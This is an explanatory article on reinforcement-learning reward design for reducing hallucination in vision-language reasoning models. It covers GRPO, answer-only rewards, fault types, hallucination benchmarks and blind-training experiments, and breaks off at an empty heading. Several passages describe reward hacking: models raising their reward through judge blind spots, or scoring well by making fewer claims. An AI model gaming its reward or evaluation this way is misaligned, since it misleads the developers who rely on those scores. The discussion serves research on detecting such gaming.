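# Reward design for suppressing hallucination in multimodal reasoning models

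## How models that reason about images are trained, and four ways they hallucinate

A multimodal reasoning model is a neural network that takes an image or video and a text question, and writes out its reasoning, called the reasoning trace, before it answers. Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many responses, a program gives each one a score (the reward), and the training procedure makes high-scoring responses more likely.

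Hallucination is content in the model's output that the image or the question does not support. A reward that depends only on the final answer does not directly discourage it, because a response can describe objects that are not in the image and still end with the right answer. To suppress hallucination, researchers add reward components, which are separate scores for visual claims, questions, reasoning steps, or the fit between the reasoning and the answer.

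### Image and question in, trace and answer out

An image encoder splits the image into small patches and converts them into vision tokens, which enter the model in one sequence with the question's tokens. The model then writes its response token by token, sampling each from a probability distribution that depends on the image, the question and everything it has written so far. As the response grows, the model's own text makes up more of this context. *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a tendency for models to rely more on this text and less on the image as reasoning gets longer.

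An early mistake also stays in the context. *HopChain* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model had to add up the dots on five ladybirds. The model overcounted three ladybirds by one dot each, added its numbers correctly, and answered 22 when the correct total was 19.

Many traces are free prose, but some follow a set format. In *Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models*, Amjith (2026) trained a small model to write sub-questions about the image, answer them, and then give a final answer.

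### The answer-only reward

The usual reward comes from text-only models. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-AI trained a language model on problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program can check. A template required the model to put its reasoning in one pair of tags and its answer in another. One rule scored the answer, another scored the use of the tags, and the two scores counted equally. The team deliberately put no constraints on the content of the reasoning because it suspected that human-defined reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover.

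Researchers call this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Wang and colleagues write the version for images as the maximisation of

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{(I,q,a)\sim\mathcal{D},\;o\sim\pi(\cdot\mid I,q)}\big[R(o,a)\big]$$

Here $I$ is the image, $q$ the question and $a$ the reference answer, all from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and $o$ is the response that the model $\pi$ samples. $R$ equals 1 if the final answer in $o$ matches $a$, and 0 otherwise. The image is an input to the model but not to $R$, so the reward does not compare the response with the image.

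This reward, usually with a small addition for following the required format, is the answer-only reward. *Faithful GRPO* (Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) gives half the weight to a correct multiple-choice answer and half to the format. Amjith counts an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer as a substring. *NoisyGRPO* (2025) rewards open-ended answers according to how similar they are in meaning to the reference, measured with an embedding model. None of these three rewards depends on whether the intermediate steps are true. One training stage of *LoopVL*, a model from September 2026, still uses an answer-only reward, which is positive for a matching answer and zero otherwise.

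### Group Relative Policy Optimization

A reward becomes a change in the model's weights through an optimisation algorithm. The common choice in this field is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network of comparable size to estimate how much reward to expect, and compares each response with that estimate. GRPO drops the second network and compares responses with one another:

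1. For each image and question, the model samples a group of $G$ complete responses, known as rollouts. DeepSeek-AI used 16 per question.
2. The reward function gives each rollout $o_i$ a score $r_i$.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

4. The result, $A_i$, is the advantage. If it is positive, the update makes the tokens of that rollout more probable, and if it is negative, less probable.

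With an answer-only reward, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. For token $t$ of rollout $i$, the algorithm then computes

$$\ell_{i,t}=\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\Big)$$

where $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of the token under the model now, divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. Averaging $\ell_{i,t}$ over the tokens of each rollout, and then over the rollouts in the group, gives a single number $\bar{\ell}$. The full objective, which training maximises, is

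$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,\bar{\ell}-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]$$

Zhang and colleagues explain that the only change for images is that the token probabilities depend on the vision tokens as well as the text.

Clipping limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the model. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, once a token with a positive advantage becomes 1.2 times as probable as it was at sampling, the clipped expression is constant and the token contributes no gradient. For a token with a negative advantage, this happens once its probability falls to 0.8 times its value at sampling.

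The last term, weighted by a coefficient $\beta$, penalizes the current model for diverging from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that the reference model is different from the model that sampled the rollouts, which lags only slightly behind the current one. *DeepSeekMath* estimates the divergence as $x-\log x-1$, where $x$ is a token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the current model. This estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise.

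The usual reason for the penalty, according to Amjith, is that without it a model might get better at the trained format while losing its general ability to understand images or write coherent language. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) switched the penalty off for training in *PaLMR*. Chen, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-CARE*, argue that it most constrains the reasoning trace, which is usually much longer than the answer, and so restricts the search for coherent reasoning.

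### Four rollouts, one invented object

Suppose a model writes four rollouts for one image and question, and two of them end in the correct answer. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1, −1. Now suppose one correct rollout describes only what the photograph shows, while the other mentions a teapot that is not there. Both have an advantage of +1, so the update reinforces them equally and makes the words about the teapot more probable.

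A format reward does not help. If all four rollouts use the right tags and format counts for half the reward, the rewards are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the advantages are the same as before.

If a fraction $p$ of the group is correct, each correct rollout has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which is about 1.73 when one rollout in four is correct and about 3.87 when one in sixteen is. So a response that reaches the right answer to a hard question through hallucination is reinforced more strongly than a sound response to an easy one, which is worse than treating the two equally. If all the rollouts are correct, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group about which responses were based on an accurate reading of the image.

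Such lucky rollouts need not be rare. Zhang and colleagues attribute them to coincidence and biases in the model. Li and colleagues call them "process hallucinations" and blame textual priors, because the model can often guess the answer from the wording of the question or from what is usually true. Answering this way, without using the image, is called a language shortcut.

Suppose a reward component that checks visual claims deducts 0.5 from the rollout with the teapot. The rewards become 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the advantages become about +1.51, +0.30, −0.90 and −0.90. The sound rollout's advantage is now five times that of the faulty one, but the faulty one's is still positive. The size of the deduction therefore matters, as does whether each component is normalised separately before they are added.

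The problem isn't specific to GRPO. StepFun, another Chinese developer, used PPO to train the model described in its *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), and Wang and colleagues use a variant that replaces the hard clip with a smooth gate. Both algorithms treat two rollouts with the same reward as equally good, whatever their traces contain.

### Four faults

In this example, a photograph shows a table with only four cups on it, arranged in a row with a blue one at the left end and three white ones to its right. The question is whether the white cups outnumber the blue ones, and the reference answer is yes. The table below gives one sound response and four that each contain a single fault.

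| Fault | Reasoning trace | Final answer | Reward for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Three cups are white and one is blue. Three is more than one, so white cups outnumber blue. | Yes | 1 |
| False visual claim | Two cups are white and one is blue. Two is more than one, so white cups outnumber blue. | Yes | 1 |
| False premise | Does the teapot hide any cups? No, all four are in full view. Three are white and one is blue, so white cups outnumber blue. | Yes | 1 |
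| Invalid step | The blue cup stands at the left end of the row, so white cups outnumber blue. | Yes | 1 |
| Contradictory answer | Three cups are white and one is blue, so white cups outnumber blue. | No | 0 |

A **false visual claim** is what most people mean by hallucination in a vision model. The claim can be about an object, an attribute such as colour, a number or a spatial relation. The miscount in the table doesn't make the answer wrong, since two is also more than one, but the same kind of error does in the ladybird example.

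**False premise.** A question assumes something the image does not show. In the table's example, every statement is true, but the image contains no teapot. The model may write such a question itself, as it does there, and a format reward like Amjith's would not catch it because it checks only that at least one sub-question with an answer is present. The premise may also come from the user. If the user asks whether white cups outnumber blue ones "beside the teapot", a model can count the cups correctly and answer yes without pointing out that there is no teapot. If the dataset's reference answer is also yes, the reward is 1.

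In *Judge Before Answer*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) generate user questions with false premises. They take a true detail from an image, replace it with a contradictory one, and write a question that states the false detail as fact while asking about something else. They sort the premises into thirteen types, including object existence, spatial relations, emotional states and commonsense knowledge.

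**Invalid step.** The stated position of the blue cup is correct and the conclusion is true, but the position is no reason to believe the conclusion. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model read a car's position correctly in each of three pictures, then concluded that the car was leaving a parking space when it was entering. *Genesis* (2026) defines a step as valid if it follows logically from the earlier steps and the visual evidence. This definition can be read strictly or leniently. If a model miscounts dots and then adds up its counts, the sum follows from the earlier steps but not from the image, so a strict reader would reject the sum as well, while a lenient one would reject only the count.

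A **contradictory answer** is one that conflicts with the conclusion of the model's reasoning trace. Chen and colleagues describe a model that recommends moving a ball to the golf tee in its trace, then answers "hit ball with club". Kancheti and colleagues treat this fault separately from inaccurate description of the image, and stress that a trace can have either fault without the other.

An answer-only reward treats a contradictory answer differently from the other hallucinations. If the trace soundly reaches a conclusion, that conclusion is correct, so an answer that contradicts it must be wrong and earns a reward of 0. A contradictory answer can be correct only if the trace also contains another error. Kancheti and colleagues give an example in which a model wrote that an image contained no visible paths, which was false, and then gave the correct answer, one. Because the two errors cancelled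 out, an answer-only reward would have given the response full reward.

Researchers disagree about which of these faults to call hallucination. Wang and colleagues, for instance, list perception errors, reasoning errors and hallucinations as separate categories. A published hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which faults it includes.

### Where a score can come from

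DeepSeek-AI's first run scored 512 rollouts at each of 10,400 training steps, more than five million in all. Nobody can grade that many traces by hand, so a reward component needs an automatic source. Four such sources are in use, and many methods combine them.

A rule-based reward comes from a program that compares strings, checks tags or does arithmetic. Rules take little compute and give the same result every time. DeepSeek-AI preferred them for reasoning tasks because, in the team's experience, learned reward models invite reward hacking, in which the model being trained raises its reward without getting better at what the reward was meant to measure. However, a simple rule cannot check whether free prose describes a photograph accurately.

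*Reference annotations* record what each training image contains, and a program or a judge model can compare a rollout with them. Kancheti and colleagues use boxes drawn around objects. If the trace gives coordinates for an object, the score depends mainly on how much the model's box overlaps the reference box. For PaLMR, Li and colleagues instead had Google's Gemini write structured descriptions listing objects, attributes and spatial relations. This is far cheaper than human annotation, but any mistake in a description becomes a mistake in the reward.

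A *judge model* is a separate language or vision-language model that reads all or part of the rollout and returns a verdict. Kancheti and colleagues use one judge that receives only the trace and the final answer, and checks whether the answer follows. A vision-language judge also receives the image and marks each descriptive sentence correct or incorrect. StepFun uses a judge to compare final answers with the reference, which handles differences in notation better than string matching does. The same judge penalises correct answers that rest on flawed reasoning.

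Some rewards are based on the model's own behaviour. Chen and colleagues keep a slowly updated copy of the model in training, show it the question and the trace, and measure the probability it assigns to the correct answer. A high probability suggests that the trace supports the answer. *Faithful-MR1* (2026) contrasts the earlier systems Perception-R1, which rewards agreement with visual annotations, and Vision-SR1, which splits the response into a visual description and language reasoning and has the model reward itself. Scores from the model itself need neither annotations nor an outside judge. But a copy of the model is likely to have the same blind spots, and may assign an answer a high probability for the same bad reasons.

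In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use rules to check the rubric criteria that rules can decide. For each of these, a language model first extracts the relevant value from the response, and the rule then checks that value. A judge assesses the remaining criteria.

The type of fault also limits which scorers can detect it. A text-only judge can detect a contradictory answer because all the evidence is in the response. To detect a false visual claim or a false premise, the scorer needs the image or a trustworthy record of what is in it. Whether a scorer needs this to detect an invalid step depends on the step. A text-only judge can see that a cup's position doesn't prove how many cups there are, but judging the parked car example requires knowing what the three pictures show.

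## How hallucination is measured in reasoning models

Most published hallucination rates come from benchmarks designed before models wrote long reasoning traces. These benchmarks check which objects a model names in a caption or whether it answers a short question correctly. Newer measures test for errors inside the trace, but they usually rely on judge models, which also make mistakes.

### Objects that a caption invents

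CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance, dates from 2018 and is still in wide use. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, defined one rate for objects and one for captions:

$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_i=\frac{\text{mentioned objects that are absent from the image}}{\text{all mentioned objects}}$$

$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_s=\frac{\text{captions that mention an absent object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

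Suppose a model writes ten captions that mention 40 objects in total. Six of those objects are absent from the images, and they appear in four captions. The object rate is 6/40, or 15%, and the caption rate is 4/10, or 40%.

A program does the counting. It maps each word to one of 80 object classes from the photograph collection MSCOCO (so "player" becomes "person"), then checks whether annotators outlined that object in the image or mentioned it in their captions. It ignores objects outside these classes, which include cups but not teapots, so CHAIR would miss the invented teapot in the earlier example.

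Rohrbach and colleagues also found an early case of a reward that made hallucination worse. They compared five captioning models with versions trained by reinforcement learning to raise CIDEr, a score for similarity to human captions. After reinforcement learning, three models hallucinated in a larger share of their captions, one in a smaller share and one in the same share. In the worst case, that share rose from 8.4% to 13.6% while CIDEr rose from 107.6 to 117.2.

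CHAIR scores depend heavily on how much a model writes. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked five models for "a short caption" of each image and then for "a brief description". With the second prompt, LLaVA's captions were about 40% longer, and the share that mentioned an object not in the image rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. InstructBLIP had the lowest hallucination rates and also wrote the shortest captions. CHAIR scores are therefore comparable only when the prompt and the length limit are the same. In *Look Carefully*, for example, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cap every caption at 64 tokens.

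AMBER adds a measure of what a description leaves out. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, annotated 1,004 images and computed four numbers from a model's description of each:

- CHAIR is the object rate defined above.
- Cover is the share of the annotated objects that the description mentions.
- Hal is the share of descriptions with at least one absent object.
- Cog is the share of mentioned objects that annotators had listed in advance as absent but easy to imagine in the scene.

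If an image has ten annotated objects and a description names five objects, four of which are among those ten, CHAIR is 20% (one of the five named objects is absent) and Cover is 40% (four of the ten annotated objects are named). Considering Cover can change how models compare. In the 2023 tests, Qwen-VL named an absent object in fewer of its descriptions than GPT-4V did (23.6% against 30.7%), but it also mentioned fewer of the annotated objects (49.4% against 67.1%).

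AMBER's version of CHAIR computes a rate for each description and averages the rates, while the original pools the objects from all descriptions first (*Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization*, 2025). The two versions are therefore not interchangeable. If one description names a single object, which is absent, and another names nine, all present, the pooled rate is 10% and the averaged rate is 50%.

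### Yes/no questions about an image

Because CHAIR was so sensitive to wording, Li and colleagues proposed POPE, the Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation. It replaces the caption with questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" Half of the questions name an object that is present and half name one that is absent. The three splits differ in how they choose the absent objects:

- The random split draws them at random.
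- The popular split uses the objects that are most common in the whole dataset.
- The adversarial split uses the objects that most often appear together with things the image does show, such as a fork when there is a dining table.

Each split has six questions for each of 500 images. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) reports a total of 27,000 questions across the three source datasets. The splits get harder in the order above. Zhu and colleagues report accuracies of 83.7%, 78.2% and 75.0% for LLaVA-1.5-7B on the MSCOCO images.

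POPE results often include an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A model that answers yes to everything has an accuracy of 50% but an F1 of about 67%. LLaVA came close to this in 2023, when it answered yes to 95% of the random split and got an accuracy of 54.4% and an F1 of 68.7%. The share of yes answers should therefore accompany any F1 score.

*HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model's answer changes when the image does. It has 1,129 yes/no questions about 346 images, 181 of which are edited versions of the others. For example, a question about which of two states is larger could come with an accurate map and with an altered one that reverses the answer. The benchmark measures accuracy in three ways: the share of single questions answered correctly, the share of images for which every question is answered correctly, and question-pair accuracy,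 which is the share of questions answered correctly for every version of the image. A model that ignores the map and answers from memory gets no credit for the pair. GPT-4V had the best question-pair accuracy in 2023, at 31.42%, and the other models were all below 16%.

Yes/no questions about whether an object is present are probably the closest of these tests to saturation. On AMBER's questions of this type, GPT-4V already had an F1 of 94.5% in 2023, compared with 82.2% for attributes and 83.2% for relations. On POPE's random split, Zhu and colleagues raised the score of LLaVA-1.5-7B, another 2023 model, to 89.0% without retraining. A gain of a point or two on such questions is therefore weak evidence about a 2026 model.

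Small models, at least, still have room to improve on HallusionBench. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3.5-4B scores 70.4%, and 74.6% after the paper's best training method. The paper's own benchmark, CWBench, also pairs each image with an edited version that has a different answer. Qwen3.5-4B gets 47.6% of these pairs right before training, and the far larger DeepSeek-V4.1 gets about 43%.

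### What captions and answers leave out

Researchers still use benchmarks such as CHAIR, POPE and AMBER for reasoning models. *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) evaluates a method for such models on all three, and also uses a GPT-4 judge to compute a sentence-level hallucination ratio.

Scoring the final answer catches some errors in the trace. In an example from *MIRAGE* (2025), a benchmark of spatial perception, a reasoning model described ten chopsticks as ten pairs and wrongly answered 20. But scoring the answer misses errors that leave it correct, like the miscounted cups in the earlier example.

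A caption measure such as CHAIR can misjudge statements when applied to the whole reasoning trace. CHAIR checks nouns, so it misses the error in "two cups are white" when there are three. It can also penalise a correct statement such as "there is no dog in the photo" because it mentions a dog.

Response length also affects the share of responses that contain a hallucination. Suppose each object a model mentions has a 2% chance of being absent from the image, independently of the others. A response that mentions ten objects then has an 18% chance of containing a hallucination, and one that mentions 50 has a 64% chance. A reasoning model that mentions more objects could therefore have more than three times its predecessor's per-response rate, even if it describes each object as accurately.

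### Labelling errors inside the trace

The direct way to measure hallucination is to label the reasoning trace itself. A judge model can split the trace into claims and check each one against the image to find the share that the image doesn't support. Alternatively, a detector can mark the exact spans of text that are wrong.

*HalluScope* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to detect hallucinations. Given an image, a question and a response, the models mark each hallucinated span, assign it one of twelve types and explain the error. The types fall under perception (misreading the image) or reasoning (drawing a wrong inference from what was read).

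Two scores measure how well the marked spans match the reference ones. Suppose the reference span is "two cups are white" and the detector marks only "two cups". The partial-match score gives a precision of 1, because both marked words belong to the reference span, and a recall of 0.5, because they cover half of it, for an F1 of 0.67. The other score divides the number of words the spans share by the number of words in either, and counts a match if the result is 0.5 or above. Here the result is 2/4, so the span counts as a match. If the detector had marked only "two", the result would be 0.25 and the span would count as missed.

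On the MHALO benchmark, HalluScope averages 64.03 out of 100 on the partial-match score and 57.57 on the stricter one, the best results among the systems compared. A hallucination rate based on its labels would still contain many errors, but the labels are useful. When Jin and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct the full diagnosis of its own responses, its accuracy rose from 68.76% to 81.17%.

The detector's training labels may omit some of the errors that matter most here. Gemini-3-Pro labelled the hallucinations already present in responses with incorrect final answers, and inserted new ones into responses with correct final answers. But a response with a correct answer can already contain a false claim, which this procedure could leave unlabelled. The detector would then learn to overlook hallucinations in the responses that an answer-only reward reinforces.

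To keep the detector from marking too much, the training reward also multiplies the overlap score by $\exp(-(n-m)^2/m)$, where $n$ is the number of marked spans and $m$ is the number of reference spans. With six marked spans and four reference spans, this factor is 0.37.

Other benchmarks try to separate reasoning errors from perception errors. *MIRAGE* (Dong, Ni and colleagues, 2025), which is unrelated to the chopstick benchmark, uses questions for which models perceive the image correctly but still reason wrongly. It scores each response for accuracy and factuality, and uses a language model to give a hallucination score. An early version of the paper reports that model size, amount of data and training stage all affect logical, fabricated and factual hallucinations, but that spatial hallucinations showed no effective improvement. Because the questions are selected for correct perception,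 a good MIRAGE score is little evidence that a model's visual claims are true.

*MM-THEBench* (2026) covers knowledge, perception and reasoning, and lists the steps that a sound solution to each question must include. Errors are not always easy to sort into these categories. In a manual inspection of 200 hallucinations, *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025) attributes roughly 16% to perception and 20% to reasoning, and finds both in about 10%. More than half fall into neither category.

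### "More Thinking, Less Seeing?"

*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu et al., 2025) provides the best-known evidence that reasoning itself can increase hallucination. It compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were trained from, at 3 and 7 billion parameters. The reasoning models did worse on five benchmarks of perception and hallucination. Models trained by reinforcement learning alone declined less than models that had first gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses.

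The reasoning models also gave less attention to vision tokens and more to the instruction, particularly in long traces. To test the effect of length, Liu and colleagues varied it in three ways:

- **Budget forcing** sets a limit on the number of reasoning tokens.
- **Test-time scaling** stops the model partway and appends the word "Wait", so that it continues reasoning.
- **Latent state steering** changes the model's internal activations. The researchers averaged the activations over long traces and over short ones, and took the difference at each layer. Adding a multiple of this difference, between −0.15 and 0.15, makes the trace shorter or longer.

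They applied these methods to five models and six benchmarks. Performance on both perception and reasoning tasks usually rose with trace length and then fell, so hallucination did not simply increase with length. The best length depended on the task. Longer traces helped on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, while performance on the hallucination benchmark MMHal peaked at short or moderate lengths. Keeping the reasoning format but leaving it empty hurt performance on both kinds of task.

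A score measured at only one reasoning length can mislead, so Liu and colleagues built a test called RH-Bench and a summary measure called RH-AUC. RH-Bench has 500 reasoning questions and 500 perception questions. GPT-4o grades open-ended answers to the perception questions from 0 to 6, and a score below 3 counts as a hallucination.

To compute RH-AUC, they run the model at $n$ different lengths and record its reasoning performance $R$ and its perception performance $H$ at each. They rescale both to run from 0 to 1, sort the results by $R$, and take the area under the curve:

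$$\text{RH-AUC}=\sum_{k=0}^{n-2}\frac{(R_{k+1}-R_k)(H_{k+1}+H_k)}{2}$$

Suppose a model's reasoning accuracy is 40%, 45% and 50% with short, medium and long traces, and its perception accuracy is 60%, 64% and 54%. Rescaling each set to run from 0 to 1 gives reasoning scores $R$ of 0, 0.5 and 1, and perception scores $H$ of 0.6, 1 and 0. The area under the curve of $H$ against $R$ is 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65. A larger area means the model keeps more of its perception performance as its reasoning improves.

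The results for the 7-billion-parameter models were:

| Model | Training | Perception accuracy | Reasoning accuracy | RH-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-OneVision | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 55.7% | 44.2% | 0.46 |
| ThinkLite-VL | Reinforcement learning | 63.3% | 50.4% | 0.52 |
| OpenVLThinker | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 59.2% | 48.9% | 0.54 |
| MM-Eureka | Reinforcement learning | 62.0% | 54.0% | 0.55 |
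| MM-R1 | Reinforcement learning | 60.3% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Ocean-R1 | Reinforcement learning | 62.3% | 51.8% | 0.63 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that larger models and models trained only by reinforcement learning balance the two abilities better. The averages support this, with exceptions such as OpenVLThinker's lead over ThinkLite-VL. The amount of training data mattered less than its type. MM-R1 was trained on only 6,000 mathematical examples, while R1-OneVision was trained on more than 150,000 examples and had the lowest score in the table.

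RH-AUC is not a hallucination rate. ThinkLite-VL, for example, has the best perception accuracy in the table but the second-lowest RH-AUC. If the rescaling uses each model's own minimum and maximum, a model that scores 20 points lower than another at every reasoning length gets the same RH-AUC. RH-Bench also grades answers rather than claims in the trace, so it can miss hallucinations that leave the answer correct. Every model in the study derives from Qwen2.5-VL, but the researchers retrained none of them, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the training method from that of the data.

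Later results are more mixed. One of Sun and colleagues' baselines, GRPO on Qwen3.5-4B, raised the HallusionBench score slightly, from 70.4% to 71.3%. It also raised the score on MMVP, one of the benchmarks on which the 2025 reasoning models had done worse, from 77.7% to 81.7%. Scores on two of their other visual benchmarks fell by one or two points. So reinforcement learning does not always damage perception, although the study's focus on visual training data may have helped. The cause of hallucination in reasoning models is also unsettled. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models*, from CVPR 2026, notes that attention to the image also decays in ordinary vision-language models, and asks whether hallucinations in reasoning models have separate causes.

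### What a claimed reduction has to show

A model's measured hallucination rate can fall even if the model does not use the image any better. Four checks address the most likely reasons.

If the judge that supplies the reward detects invented objects but misses miscounts, training will remove the invented objects and leave the miscounts. Measuring with the same judge at test time will then show almost no hallucination. This is a form of reward hacking, and a second judge exposes the problem only if it catches the errors the first one misses. A sample of human labels is a better check. Guan and colleagues graded the answers of two models by hand and found almost no difference from their GPT-4 grader. They also averaged three runs of the grader because its verdicts varied from run to run. But their grader only had to compare a short answer with a reference, which is much easier than checking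 a reasoning trace against a photograph.

A drop in hallucination should not come at the expense of detail or coverage, since the easiest way for a model to make fewer false claims is to make fewer claims overall. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) calls this risk suppression. It tests six methods that reduce hallucination during text generation, without retraining, on three older 7-billion-parameter models. On LLaVA-NeXT, the CHAIR caption rate and the share of real objects mentioned had a correlation of 0.73. AMBER's Hal and Cover had a correlation of 0.70. Two methods lowered the CHAIR rate without reducing the share of real objects mentioned, but none clearly improved both.

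Training may behave differently from these methods, but a reward that only penalises false claims creates the same incentive. For a reasoning trace, the natural equivalent of Cover is the number of correct and relevant visual claims, which should be reported next to the number of false ones.

Evaluations of hallucination should also check that accuracy has not fallen. Fazli and colleagues also ran their six methods on MMStar, a benchmark whose designers removed questions that a model can answer from the text alone. Only two of the 18 combinations of method and model improved fine-grained perception by more than one point. Results should be broken down by type of task, because averages can conceal large changes. For example, one method raised LLaVA-1.5's mathematics score by 6.4 points but lowered its science and technology score by 10.4.

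A new reward usually comes with new training images and questions, which may reduce hallucination by themselves. A fair baseline therefore has the same starting model, data and number of training steps, but an answer-only reward. The choice of baseline can account for most of a reported gain. On HallusionBench, the best method of Sun and colleagues scores 4.2 points above Qwen3.5-4B before further training, but only 0.9 points above the simpler training method it builds on.

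## What happens when only the final answer is rewarded

An answer-only reward can reinforce a response that describes things the image does not show, like the invented teapot in the earlier example. How much this matters depends on how often a model can reach the right answer without using the image. Researchers test this with blind training, in which they replace the training images with blank ones, keep the questions and reward the same, and then test the model on real images. If answer-only training mainly taught models to read images, blind training would improve their performance very little.

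It often produces half or more of the usual accuracy gain on common training sets, but almost no gain on questions designed so that only the image contains the answer.

### Training on blank, random and incomplete inputs

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on Geometry3K, a set of about 3,000 geometry problems with diagrams. They used GRPO with five rollouts per problem and an answer-only reward. One run used the normal data, and three others each corrupted it in a different way:

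- **Blank images** replaced every diagram.
- **Random images** from elsewhere in the dataset replaced the correct ones.
- **Text removal** deleted the question and the conditions stated with it, sometimes leaving only a general instruction to answer step by step.

The table shows accuracy in per cent on four benchmarks of visual mathematics. All the tests used normal images and text.

| Size | Training data | MathVision | MathVerse | MathVista | WeMath | Average |
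|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | No further training | 18.2 | 34.8 | 51.4 | 54.5 | 39.7 |
| 3B | Normal | 22.7 | 37.7 | 58.4 | 60.1 | 44.7 |
| 3B | Blank images | 21.0 | 35.1 | 56.4 | 56.6 | 42.3 |
| 3B | Random images | 20.9 | 35.8 | 58.0 | 55.2 | 42.5 |
| 3B | Text removed | 20.0 | 35.5 | 58.5 | 55.3 | 42.3 |
| 7B | No further training | 27.7 | 45.2 | 67.0 | 63.7 | 50.9 |
| 7B | Normal | 28.1 | 47.6 | 70.0 | 68.4 | 53.5 |
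| 7B | Blank images | 28.4 | 48.9 | 68.5 | 66.8 | 53.2 |
| 7B | Random images | 27.3 | 49.9 | 71.4 | 68.3 | 54.2 |
| 7B | Text removed | 26.8 | 49.4 | 70.1 | 67.8 | 53.5 |

With the 3B model, each kind of corrupted data produced about half the gain of normal data. With the 7B model, corrupted data worked about as well as normal data, and random images gave the best average. Their lead over normal training is only 0.7 points and comes entirely from MathVerse and MathVista, so it is safer to call the result a tie, which is still surprising because the random images had nothing to do with the questions.

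Training on blank images also worked with other datasets. With MMR1-V0, a set of 7,000 visual math problems, blind training raised the 7B model's average to 54.8%, compared with 55.3% for normal training. With CLEVR, which asks about computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, the average was 52.4% after blind training and 51.9% after normal training.

### How an invented diagram earns a reward

Before training, the 7B model answered 9.7% of Geometry3K problems correctly when given blank images. If every rollout had that chance of success, about 40% of groups of five would contain at least one correct answer. In a group with exactly one correct rollout, GRPO gives that rollout an advantage of +2 and each of the others −0.5. The update therefore strongly reinforces the reasoning that happened to reach the correct answer, including whatever the model invented about the diagram.

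Zhang and colleagues suggest that this helps because some lucky traces contain sound reasoning. For example, a model might invent a side length and then apply the right theorem. Most traces with invented details end in wrong answers, which training discourages.

Two of their results support this explanation. When the test images are blank, blind-trained models do little or no better than normally trained ones, which suggests that blind training didn't teach them to guess what was in a missing diagram. The 7B model averages 31.5% after blind training and 30.7% after normal training, and the 3B model does slightly worse after blind training. The gains from normal training also point to better reasoning about text. MathVerse presents its problems in several versions that put more or less of the information in the text. Normal training raised the 7B model's accuracy by 5.0 points on the version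 with the most text, but by only 0.8 points on the "vision intensive" one.

Other traces reach the correct answer by luck, through reasoning that is not sound at all. *Thinking with Deltas* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a model trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The question gives two angles, 35° and 40°, and asks for a third. Without the diagram, the model added the two angles to get 75°, then chose 105°, the correct option.

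The trained models still use images at test time, including the one that saw no real images during reinforcement learning. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the test images with blank ones, the average score fell from 53.5% to 30.7% for the normally trained 7B model and from 53.2% to 31.5% for the blind-trained one.

Gao and colleagues report a much smaller fall for a 7B model trained with GRPO, from 62.0% to 59.8%, and conclude that such models make little use of images. This result is hard to reconcile with the others. Their model scores 37.8% on Geometry3K with blank images, while Zhang and colleagues' blind-trained model scores 14.1%. The two groups used different training sets, which may explain part of the difference. But on MathVista, Gao and colleagues' trained model scores 64.8% with a blank image, while the untrained model scores 32.4% when part of the image is masked. Their estimate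 should carry little weight until someone reproduces it.

Zhang and colleagues' study mostly concerns geometry and other visual mathematics, where much of the difficulty lies in reasoning after the model has read the diagram. The results may not apply to questions about photographs, where reading the image can be the whole task. Like RH-AUC, the benchmark scores depend on answers, so they do not show whether blind training leads to more false claims in the reasoning trace.

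### Which skills improve

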